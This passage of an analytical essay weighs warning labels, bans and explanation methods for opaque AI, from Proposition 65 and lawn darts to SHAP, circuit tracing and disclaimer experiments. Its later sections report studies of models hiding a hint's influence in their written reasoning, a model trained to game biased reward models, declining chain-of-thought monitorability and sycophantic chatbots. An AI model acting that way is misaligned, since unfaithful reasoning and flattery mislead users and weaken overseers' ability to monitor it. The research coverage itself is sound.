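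Supporters of Proposition 65 have a better reply, which is that the law influences manufacturers rather than shoppers. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) reports on interviews with 32 business leaders at major manufacturers and retailers. Seventy-eight per cent said the law had prompted businesses to change their products' ingredients. Among the manufacturers, 63 per cent said it also led to changes in products they sold outside California. Companies hated the idea of putting a cancer warning on their products and preferred to remove the chemical. If that is right, warnings can protect even people who no longer pay attention to them.

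Business leaders may overstate how responsible their industries are, so it helps to measure the chemicals in people's bodies. *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States* examined levels of 37 chemicals in blood and urine from a national health survey. Levels generally fell across the country whether or not a chemical was on California's list, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the law. The typical level of bisphenol A (BPA), an ingredient of some plastics, fell 15 per cent after California listed it. Over the same period, the level of bisphenol S, a close relative that wasn't listed, rose 20 per cent. Some manufacturers had apparently replaced BPA with bisphenol S.

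An AI company could avoid a label in a similar way. A lender that had to mark its credit model "opaque" might attach an after-the-fact explanation to the same neural network and declare it explained. A label also puts pressure on makers only if they have some way to escape it. A manufacturer can take a chemical out of a product, but nobody knows how to make a large language model whose workings people can follow, so its developer would have to keep the opacity label. A label for failing a test would be a better incentive, because the developer could fix the fault and retake the test.

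### Removing a hazard before warning about it

Safety engineers usually treat a warning as one of the last things to try. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US government's institute for workplace safety, ranks five kinds of measure from generally most to least effective: eliminating the hazard, substituting something safer, engineering controls such as a guard on a machine, administrative controls that change how people work, and protective equipment. The University of Notre Dame's *Hierarchy of Controls*, based on an American industrial standard, puts warnings fourth out of five, alongside administrative controls.

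A hospital worried about a program that suggests drug doses could follow the same order. It could leave the doses to its pharmacists or replace the program with an interpretable model. If it kept the program, it could have ordinary software reject any dose above a fixed maximum, which doesn't require knowing how the program works. Warning nurses that the program is sometimes wrong would come last. The list is a rule of thumb, though, and it leaves out the benefits people lose when a hazard is removed. If the pharmacists make more mistakes than the program, removing it would hurt patients.

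American courts have developed a similar rule for defective products. In the Texas Supreme Court case *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), Roberto Martinez was injured when a 16-inch tyre exploded as he was fitting it to a 16.5-inch rim. A prominent label on the tyre, with a picture of a worker flying through the air, warned users never to do this and never to lean over the tyre while inflating it, which Martinez had also done. Goodrich argued that a tyre that was safe for anyone who followed the label could not be defective.

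The court disagreed and upheld the award of damages. Competitors had used a stronger design for the tyre's edge by the early 1980s, and Goodrich adopted it in 1991, a year after making this tyre. The court followed a leading summary of American law, under which a company must design a danger out of its product if it reasonably can, rather than leave users with a warning and a substantial risk. One of Goodrich's engineers agreed at the trial that people may not see a warning but will always encounter the design.

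Martinez ignored the label because he had just taken a 16-inch tyre off the same rim and assumed that the rim was 16 inches too. A warning doesn't help someone who doesn't realise that it applies. Similarly, a notice that a program is unreliable for patients unlike those in its training data might not help a doctor who can't find out who those patients were.

The dissenting judges pointed out that few reported accidents of this kind involved tyres with this label, so the label may well have prevented some. The majority accepted that warnings are one factor in deciding whether a product is reasonably safe. The rule the majority followed also helps supporters of labels, because it treats a good warning as normally enough when no safer design is feasible.

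Applied to AI, this rule would lead to roughly Rudin's answer if an interpretable model performs as well as the black box and being able to follow its calculation makes mistakes easier to catch. The lender should then use the interpretable model, and a notice would not excuse using the black box. Nobody can offer an interpretable replacement for a language model, so the case for warnings is stronger there. But a developer may still be able to make its product safer in other ways, for example by requiring a person to confirm a payment before the product sends it.

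The EU's new directive on defective products, which covers software, has a similar principle. Genorma's *Reinforced role of European standards in the context of the new Directive* explains that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe and that AI providers count as manufacturers. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024).

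### Eighteen years of warnings on lawn darts

Opponents of labels sometimes cite lawn darts, which Americans threw at plastic rings on the grass. The darts were about a foot long, weighted and metal-tipped. In 1970 the FDA, which then regulated them, proposed a complete ban. After receiving a petition, it settled for keeping them out of toy shops and requiring a label on the package. The label carried a warning that the darts could cause serious or fatal injury, along with directions to read the instructions and keep the darts out of children's reach.

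Children went on playing with lawn darts despite the warning labels. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC 1988) estimated that hospital emergency rooms treated 6,100 people for lawn dart injuries from 1978 to 1986, about 81 per cent of them under 15. The commission knew of three deaths, of children aged 4, 7 and 13. Many of the injured were bystanders, according to CPSC's *Lawn Darts Can Cause Serious or Fatal Head Injuries and Death*, so a buyer who read the label and accepted the risk also accepted it for other people.

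Many shops ignored the rules, so the history doesn't clearly show how well warnings work. The commission's survey found many packages without the proper label and darts on sale where they weren't allowed. But the most recent death hadn't involved any violation, and the commission's technical staff concluded that selling the darts only to adults did not keep children from using them.

The text of the ban, reprinted in CPSC (2016), gives another reason parents may have underestimated the danger. The darts' tips didn't look sharp enough to pierce anything, but a falling dart was heavy and narrow enough to go through a child's skull. The label mentioned fatal injury without explaining this, so a supporter of specific warnings could fairly reply that nobody had tried a specific warning.

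Commissioner Carol Dawson made a similar objection when she voted against the ban in May 1988. She said she wouldn't buy such darts, but added, "I am not prepared to make that absolute choice for every other American." She wanted to try stricter rules for sellers and better enforcement first, since a ban was the commission's most extreme measure. Commissioner Anne Graham answered that after 18 years the compromise had plainly failed. The final vote later that year was 2 to 0, with Dawson abstaining. CPSC noted that Congress had already passed its own ban.

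The US Consumer Product Safety Commission first planned to exempt lawn darts that couldn't puncture a skull. It ended up banning all lawn darts because it couldn't find a feasible standard for identifying those that posed an unreasonable risk. Regulators who can't measure how dangerous an AI system is might have to adopt an equally broad rule.

Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, cite the lawn dart ban as a precedent for prohibiting unsafe AI systems. They praise the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission for acting after just a few deaths. The ban is a reasonable precedent for prohibiting a system that has been hurting people despite its warnings, but a poor one for prohibiting a system because it is opaque. The commission knew exactly how lawn darts injured children and had a good estimate of how often. People could also play other games instead, whereas a hospital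 that had to give up an opaque cancer-detection program might have nothing as good to replace it.

The ban also didn't remove the need for warnings. In May 1997 a lawn dart pierced the skull of a seven-year-old boy in Elkhart, Indiana, and injured his brain. Old sets were still lying in garages and basements, and the CPSC could only tell parents again to destroy them (CPSC, 1997). A government that banned an AI model after people had downloaded copies would be in a similar position.

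## Can an opaque system be explained after the fact?

If people could get a reliable account of why a system produced each output, opacity alone would not justify a ban or a warning. Rudin's argument that such accounts must sometimes be wrong doesn't establish how often they are wrong or whether the mistakes matter. Even a rough account of Dun & Bradstreet's method might have correctly explained why the woman in Austria failed the credit check.

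Some methods estimate how much each input contributed to an output, and others trace the calculation inside the model. Language models also write out reasoning that looks like an explanation.

### Dividing the credit among the inputs

LIME and SHAP are two of the most popular methods for explaining predictions made from data in tables. Both change the inputs, record what happens to the output and give each input a number for its effect. The invented credit models below use only two facts about an applicant, to keep the sums short. The percentages are predicted risks of default.

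| Applicant's problems | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Unpaid court debt only | 25% | 30% | 50% |
| Short credit history only | 25% | 30% | 40% |
| Both | 55% | 55% | 40% |

Suppose an applicant with both problems wants to know why model A puts her risk at 55 per cent. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), imitates the black box with a simple model that only has to be right about cases like hers. The program makes altered copies of her application by deleting some of the facts, runs the black box on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then looks for the simple model g with the lowest value of

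sum over all copies of [closeness × (black box's output − g's output)²] + complexity of g

Here g can be a points table with a starting value and some points for each problem. With two problems, there are only four different copies. If a copy with one problem deleted counts half as much as the original, and a copy with both deleted counts a quarter, the best-fitting table gives each problem 23.3 points. If all four count equally, each problem gets 20. Whoever runs LIME chooses the weights, and neither choice is obviously wrong. Both figures understate the court debt's effect on this applicant's risk. Without the debt, her risk under model A would be 25 per cent, which is 30 points lower.

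The points table can't show that the two problems are worse together. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that if a black box behaves irregularly even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits and showing the user the result.

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a prize among players. As the textbook chapter *Shapley Values* explains, the players are the facts about the applicant, and the prize is the difference between her prediction and the average one. The rule is

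SHAP value of an input = average, over every order in which the inputs could be revealed, of the change in the expected prediction when that input is revealed

Suppose half of all applicants have a court debt, half have a short history, and the two are unrelated. Model A's average prediction is then 30 per cent. Someone who learned only about the debt would expect 40 per cent, halfway between 25 and 55. The debt adds 10 points if it comes first (30 to 40) and 15 if it comes second (40 to 55), so it is credited with the average, 12.5 points. The short history also gets 12.5, and 30 + 12.5 + 12.5 = 55. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, so software often has to estimate the values.

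Lundberg and Lee proved that only one method that adds up contributions in this way has a certain set of desirable properties. This is a good reason to prefer SHAP to an improvised rule, but the applicant may have a question that no way of dividing up the contributions can answer.

### How correct numbers mislead

If the lender accepts risks of up to 25 per cent, the applicant may wonder whether paying off the court debt would get her the loan. It would under model A, but under model B her risk would only fall to 30 per cent and the lender would refuse her again. She can't tell from the explanation which model the lender uses, because both put her risk at 55 per cent now and SHAP attributes 12.5 points to each problem under both.

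Model C is more troubling. It puts her risk at 40 per cent, 5 points above its average of 35, and SHAP attributes all 5 points to the court debt and none to the short history. But if she paid the debt, her risk would still be 40 per cent, because model C gives everyone with a short history the same figure. SHAP's arithmetic is correct. If a lender knows nothing else about an applicant, learning of a court debt raises the expected risk from 35 to 45 per cent. SHAP includes that increase in its calculation, even though the debt makes no difference in her case.

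*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree with the same fault. Of its four inputs, the only one irrelevant to the prediction gets the largest score. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that a relevant input can score zero, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) contains further proofs of this kind. These critics call an input irrelevant, roughly, if the other inputs determine the prediction without it. A defender of SHAP could reject that definition, though an applicant who had paid off a debt without changing the decision would probably accept it.

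Explanations can mislead professionals too. In a hypothetical case from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease. The SHAP value for age is negative for a 43-year-old patient and about zero for 53-year-olds, so the doctor concludes that the model would give this patient a higher risk if he were older. When the researchers changed only the age in one such case, the predicted risk fell. The SHAP values of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, can also change with age, and a plot for age alone doesn't show those changes.

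This can't happen with an additive model, where the SHAP values for age trace the model's own curve for age. SHAP is therefore most trustworthy for additive models, but people need it least there because anyone who has the model can look at the curve directly.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) turns that observation into a theorem. The applicant could start with a list of every model the lender might be using. She would cross out the models that don't give the prediction she received, then those that wouldn't give the explanation she received. The explanation is informative if the second step further narrows down how the lender's model could treat other people.

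SHAP fails this test if the lender's model could be a decision tree of any depth. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average and its outputs for people who match her exactly on at least one input. If the inputs are precise measurements, hardly anyone matches her. A tree with enough splits could therefore produce any outputs for any finite group of other people without changing her SHAP values. If the tree can have no more than three levels of splits, it has at most eight outputs, and the explanation becomes informative.

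Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods, including some that report the nearest case with a different outcome. The theorem describes the worst case, and most lenders' models are probably much less erratic than the ones in the proof. But the applicant can't tell this from the explanation, and the lender may not have checked.

### Asking the model directly

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that SHAP and some similar methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a fairly flexible model behaves. They also point out that once someone has a definite question, running the model repeatedly can work better. To answer the applicant's question about her debt, the lender needs to run the model only once, with the debt removed and everything else unchanged, and read the new risk.

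The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested this kind of answer in the Austrian case. But several facts about a person's life can change at once. In another hypothetical from Günther and colleagues, a bank refuses a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She saves $5,000 a year and returns at 34 with the full amount. The bank was right that $14,000 would have been enough at 32, but a complicated model might refuse her at 34. It might also refuse someone who had saved more than the bank suggested.

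One proposal is an "explanation card" that gives advice and states how far it holds. A sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit records, advises an applicant to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. It adds that the advice holds for any larger sum as long as she doesn't open a current account, that her housing doesn't matter, and that a change in her job or number of dependants might alter the decision.

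A regulator could certify a card like this today, at least for a decision tree, because the splits show exactly where the decision changes. With a large neural network, the lender might only be able to test many points within the stated limits, and the certificate should then say how many. SHAP values would support a much weaker certificate. An inspector could confirm that the lender had calculated them correctly, but a low score for sex or postcode wouldn't prove that the model had ignored it. Testing the model directly, by resubmitting old applications with the sex changed, would give better evidence.

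These methods are still useful to developers looking for faults. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity and was right 94 per cent of the time on held-out examples. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. A developer can check a clue like this against the data, but a refused applicant usually has no way to check an explanation. A neat explanation may even make people rely more on a wrong decision.

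### Tracing the calculation inside a language model

LIME and SHAP use only a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers who have a language model's weights can record every number it computes, but the numbers are hard to interpret because a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated concepts. One suspected reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

Anthropic tried to get around this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025). The researchers built a partial copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models, in which 30 million "features" replaced the neurons. Only a few features are active at a time. Many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas, and the researchers labelled each one by looking at the texts that activate it. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which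 features influenced which others and the output, and removed the weak connections.

Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the phrase or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The graph showed both a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct one that skips Texas.

The graph describes the copy, so the researchers tested it on the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". These results are much stronger evidence for the explanation than its plausibility alone, because a wrong account of the calculation would probably have predicted the wrong change.

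The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then revealed only a small part of what the model did. The copy doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so every graph includes error terms that nobody can interpret. The method also doesn't explain how the model moves information from one word to another. People need a few hours to understand the graphs even for prompts of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, and a chatbot may handle thousands of words in one conversation.

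In one case study resembling a safety inspection, the researchers examined a model deliberately trained to please biased scoring programs. As a result of this training, the model ended a list of law schools with advice to call 911 if the reader ever witnessed a crime in 42 per cent of 50 answers. Suppressing features related to the bias cut this to 6 per cent.

The same model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. Suppressing the bias features changed its answer to "vegetables", but the graph also showed stronger paths to "chocolate" that didn't depend on those features. Although the researchers knew what fault to look for, which an inspector usually wouldn't, the features they linked to it accounted for only part of the behaviour.

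### Could anyone certify that a dangerous mechanism is absent?

Lindsey and colleagues write that their method would very likely miss important computations related to safety, so finding nothing should make people only slightly more confident. Suppose that one model in ten has a dangerous mechanism, and that an inspection detects a quarter of these and never raises a false alarm. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance of danger falls from 10 per cent to

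(0.1 × 0.75) ÷ (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) = 7.7 per cent

An inspection that detected 99 per cent of the mechanisms would reduce it to about 0.1 per cent. Nobody knows the real detection rate, which is another obstacle to certification. Researchers could estimate it by planting faults in test models and having inspectors search the models without being told about the faults, but real faults might be harder to find than planted ones.

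Assessments from 2026 don't suggest that the gap has closed. In January, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, judged that looking inside models could not yet replace reading their written reasoning. In May, Orgad, Barez and colleagues complained in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) that research on models' inner workings had had little practical effect. Many studies of language models examine only how a model chooses a single next word. In one comparison, simpler techniques, such as changing the prompt, often controlled a model's behaviour better than methods based on its internals.

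Orgad and colleagues are still hopeful. They cite a safety audit of Claude that included an analysis of its internal computations, and argue that black-box testing alone could hardly show that a model has no hidden trigger or capacity to deceive. That may be true, and it gives regulators a reason to fund the research, but it doesn't justify accepting the present methods as proof.

For now, a regulator could certify a positive finding, for example that a particular group of features affects the answer to a particular prompt. Others could repeat the experiment if they had the model's weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for running such experiments on popular models whose weights are public. For a closed model, the regulator would need the company's cooperation. Circuit tracing provides far too little evidence to certify that a large language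 model contains no dangerous mechanism.

### Does written reasoning reflect what drove the answer?

Anyone who understands the subject can read a model's written reasoning and look for mistakes without special tools. But that reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic study, tested whether models' stated reasoning matches how they reach their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it, and an accurate account of its reasoning would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25 per cent of such cases, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39 per cent.

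Someone who read only the reasoning would therefore usually have missed the hint's influence. If a hiring program behaved like this, an applicant's name could affect the program's decision while its written explanation covered only her qualifications.

Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing to examine one such case more directly. They found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a calculation and a suggested answer, started from that answer and invented an intermediate result that would lead to it, although its written steps looked like ordinary working. This is only one example from a small model, but it shows that a model's written reasoning can run in the opposite direction to its computation.

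A reasonable objection is that hints are an unfair test, because a model can use a hint without writing anything down, just as a person can copy an answer without doing any working. In a long calculation, however, models of the usual designs have to write down some of the steps. The Frontier Model Forum therefore expects written reasoning to be most revealing about harms that require complex reasoning, and accepts that it will miss simpler ones. Korbak and colleagues also think written reasoning is worth monitoring, though they say that this, like all other known methods of oversight, lets some misbehaviour go unnoticed.

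The objection is a reason to trust written reasoning on hard problems more than the hint experiments suggest, but only while models need to write out their reasoning to solve them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to solve problems without writing out the reasoning to progress in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, tend to solve more problems this way. Some design changes also increase this ability, which is one reason for proposals to restrict models that reason without readable text. OpenAI expects written reasoning to become less useful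 for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

These newer studies measure something different from Anthropic's. A model that could solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write down exactly how it solved it, so the results don't prove that today's models describe their reasoning less faithfully than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. But they weaken the main reason for trusting written reasoning, which was that the model had no other way to get the answer.

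A regulator could certify a score on a particular test, for example that a model mentioned the hint in 90 per cent of the cases where the hint changed its answer. The certificate should name the version of the model and the kind of question, since a result on exam questions might not carry over to loan applications. Even a good score wouldn't show that the reasons in one applicant's file were the real ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many techniques for monitoring AI are new and that researchers don't yet understand their limits well.

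Publishing the reasoning could also make it less reliable. If customers and journalists read it, a company has an incentive to train the model to write reasoning that looks good, whether or not it matches the computation. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to avoid such training where they can, so it doesn't recommend making the full reasoning public. The concern is sensible, though the Forum's members also have their own reasons to prefer secrecy. A regulator could deal with both problems by inspecting the unedited reasoning in confidence, but the refused applicant would have to trust the inspector's account.

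## Do general warnings change what people do?

The maker of an opaque system can tell users that an output may be wrong even when nobody can reliably explain why the system produced it. Many companies do this with one short line that is the same for every question.

### From doubting an answer to acting on it

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates scepticism, meaning recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking, from verification and reliance. Suppose an insurer's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that her policy covers a broken window. She might doubt the answer but not check it because the policy is 60 pages long, or she might check and misread the clause. She might also ignore the chatbot without ever finding the mistake.

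A warning that makes people more sceptical can therefore have a small effect on what they do:

people who catch the error = people given a wrong answer × share who doubt it × share of doubters who check × share of checks that succeed

Suppose 1,000 customers get a wrong answer. If 20 per cent doubt it, half of those check it and 60 per cent of the checks succeed, 60 people catch the error. A warning that doubled the share of doubters to 40 per cent would raise this to 120. A survey would find twice as many doubters, but if everyone who doesn't catch the error accepts the answer, the number misled would fall only from 940 to 880.

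Blanchard and colleagues reviewed experiments in which people used AI for product searches, medical decisions, writing and other tasks. General warnings, which are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review. Nearly all the researchers measured reliance, but few directly measured scepticism or verification, so when a warning fails, it is often unclear whether people missed it, believed it but didn't check, or checked badly.

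In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, telling people that AI is unreliable lowered their general trust in it but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims that an AI had written. By contrast, *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports on a test of defences against manipulative chatbots in which one warning, timed to appear when it was needed, made people comply less often. They didn't report noticing more manipulation, so a survey of their awareness would have missed the benefit.

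### Medical students and a second opinion from ChatGPT

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a familiar general warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short cases, each with signs of two possible diagnoses. After a student chose a diagnosis, a message attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other, and the student could switch. A randomly chosen group saw the warning displayed prominently with the message.

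Students who saw the warning changed 15.9 per cent of their diagnoses, and those who did not see it changed 15.3 per cent. If the warning had made students more cautious about the advice, those who saw it should have changed a smaller share.

The paper's title overstates these results. The researchers compared the groups using an odds ratio, the odds of switching with the warning divided by the odds without it. Their estimate was 1.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. Given that 15.3 per cent switched without a warning, that interval means the true figure with a warning could be anywhere from roughly 8 to 32 per cent. The trial therefore can't rule out that the warning halves or doubles the influence of the advice.

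The students also relied so little on ChatGPT that a warning had little reliance to reduce. On a scale from 0 (ignoring advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), they averaged 0.15, compared with 0.30 in earlier research on advice. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already nearly as low as it could go. A patient who trusts the chatbot more might respond differently to a warning.

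The trial measured reliance but not over-reliance, because each case fitted both diagnoses and a student who switched hadn't necessarily made a mistake. The unwarned students had also probably seen the same warning many times while using ChatGPT. If so, the trial measured the effect of showing it once more, which may not show how it affects someone reading it for the first time.

The warning may have slightly changed how the students thought. Among those who kept their original diagnosis, 60 per cent of the warned group explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51 per cent of the others. If the warning had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time.

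### Cases where a general warning may have helped

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* provides the best evidence for general warnings, from experiments with a much easier task. Participants classified tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI made recommendations and was always wrong about samples with 60 per cent dark cells. Before starting, everyone read that such systems can help to reduce human error. Some also read that AI systems aren't infallible and can make biased or wrong recommendations. Later, participants continued without the AI.

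The table gives the share of the 60-per-cent-dark samples that people got wrong in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. The second experiment had 198 participants and the third had 243.

| | Warned | Not warned | Never had the AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, AI on | 17% | 30% | (no such group) |
| Second experiment, AI off | 14% | 28% | (no such group) |
| Third experiment, AI on | 32% | 35% | 4% |
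| Third experiment, AI off | 15% | 24% | 6% |

In the second experiment, the warning cut these errors by almost half. The third repeated the test under a plan registered in advance, and the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. The researchers still see a benefit after the AI was switched off, because the unwarned group then did clearly worse than people who had never had its help, while the warned group did not differ significantly from them. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups wasn't statistically significant either, so the benefit is uncertain.

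More than 80 per cent of each group in the third experiment said they had noticed errors in the AI's recommendations. Participants estimated its error rate at about 20 per cent, close to the true 16.7 per cent. Yet they still got wrong about a third of the samples on which the AI misled them, while people working without the AI got almost all of those samples right.

This was close to an ideal setting for a general warning, since participants only had to look at the sample again to verify an answer. A patient who wonders whether a chatbot is right about a drug interaction can't check so easily. The comparison may also have favoured the warning, because the unwarned group had just read a sentence praising AI with nothing to balance it. But that resembles real life. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the organisation that posts a disclaimer also advertises the product, which can undo the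 scepticism the disclaimer is meant to create.

The wording may matter as well. In the first experiment, people followed the AI's bad advice less after reading that it was wrong 20 per cent of the time, but not after reading the equivalent statement that it was right 80 per cent of the time. A company that has to publish its system's reliability would presumably state how often the system is right.

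*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports an older classroom experiment in which students in a Canadian database course used a tutor based on OpenAI's GPT-4. The 199 students who completed the assignment answered the first question alone, then revised their answers with the tutor's help. For some of them, the tutor ended each reply by mentioning its limitations and asking them to check what it had said.

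Students' scores fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1 when they revised their answers, because the question was hard and the tutor often explained it badly. But their confidence in their answers rose by almost a full point on a seven-point scale. Students who saw the disclaimers lost 0.05, compared with 0.14 for the others, and changed fewer answers on average (1.04 compared with 1.26).

Bo and colleagues conclude that the disclaimers helped and recommend them as an easy precaution. The evidence is only suggestive, because chance could explain the difference in marks (p = 0.06) and, more easily, the difference in changes (p = 0.19). The clearest effect was that students who saw disclaimers wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22. They may have been giving it more context or questioning its replies.

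Some students didn't think checking should be their job. One wanted a guarantee that the tutor's teaching mistakes would count against the tutor, not the student. Others said they would trust the tutor if their professor approved it. Warning these students to verify everything means asking them to do work they expected the university to have done already.

A warning that makes people accept fewer errors doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a warning makes people reject an extra tenth of each. They avoid two errors but lose eight correct answers. Blanchard and colleagues describe a later experiment in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with a language model's advice. A constant disclaimer reduced over-reliance in some conditions, but it generally didn't make people better at telling when to follow the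 advice. It can't help with that because it is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Labels on a chatbot that takes the user's side

Many chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they flatter users and agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In their experiments, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

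Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether labels could prevent this. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. Each person sent eight messages, and the researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner above the chat for the whole conversation, in one of three versions:

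- The mildest was an identity notice, "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- Another identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The most severe repeated that warning and added that such behaviour has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and said how far they thought they had been in the right and whether they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves. The table shows how each label changed the average answer, in standard deviations, compared with no label. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

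| Outcome | Identity notice | Warning of flattery | Warning of flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | no clear change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | no clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Seeing it as objective | no clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | no clear change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in being right | −0.05 (−0.15 to +0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
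| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.14) | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

The identity notice had no detectable effect on any outcome, which is unsurprising because people who sign up to chat with an AI already know what it is. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also found no effect from an identity notice in a separate experiment. The two stronger labels lowered trust slightly. A fall of 0.18 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of the unlabelled group to about the 43rd. Neither label clearly changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

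Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a gap between perception and influence, but the gap may be narrower than that suggests. The label that mentioned harms reduced trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 and belief in being right by a similar amount, 0.09, although only the first result was statistically significant. The researchers decided in advance that an effect of at least 0.15 would be worth having. The intervals for both stronger labels' effects on belief in being right include benefits larger than that, as does the interval for the flattery warning's effect on willingness to repair. A small benefit is therefore still possible, but the experiment makes a large one very unlikely.

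Everyone in the experiment talked to the same flattering chatbot, so the results don't show how much damage the labels had to undo in this group. The experiment also recorded only what people said they intended to do, and nobody checked who apologised.

The stronger labels named the fault rather than warning in general terms, so the result is a problem for anyone who hopes that specific wording alone will fix warnings. But the labels didn't tell people which replies were flattery, and someone who accepts that a chatbot flatters its users may still believe it is right about her quarrel with her sister. Ibrahim and colleagues mention research showing that people tend to think others are more susceptible to a bias than they are themselves. They also note that the labels didn't make people feel any less understood or cared for, and that flattery may work through those feelings.

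United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* gives a different reason, based on a formal model of sycophancy. Even a user who knows that a chatbot is biased towards agreeing can't entirely discount its replies, because they still contain some information. Suppose someone is in the right in half of her quarrels, and her chatbot agrees with her every time she is right and 80 per cent of the time she is wrong. When it agrees, the chance that she is right is

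(0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 56 per cent

A user who knows exactly how biased a chatbot is should still become a little more confident when it agrees with her. If it agreed every time, its agreement would be no evidence that she was right, and a perfectly logical user would ignore it. The chatbot in the experiment agreed almost every time, but the labels warned only that it "may" agree with people who are wrong, so users couldn't know how much to discount its agreement. A chatbot can also mislead users with true statements, by choosing facts that support their views and leaving out the rest.

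### Have medical disclaimers disappeared?

Some AI models have largely stopped giving one kind of general warning, the medical disclaimer. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer said something like "I am not qualified to give medical advice".

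| Year of the models' release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

Only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, represents 2022. It gave disclaimers in 80.7 per cent of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3 per cent of those about the safety of medicines. Two of the four models from 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, gave none.

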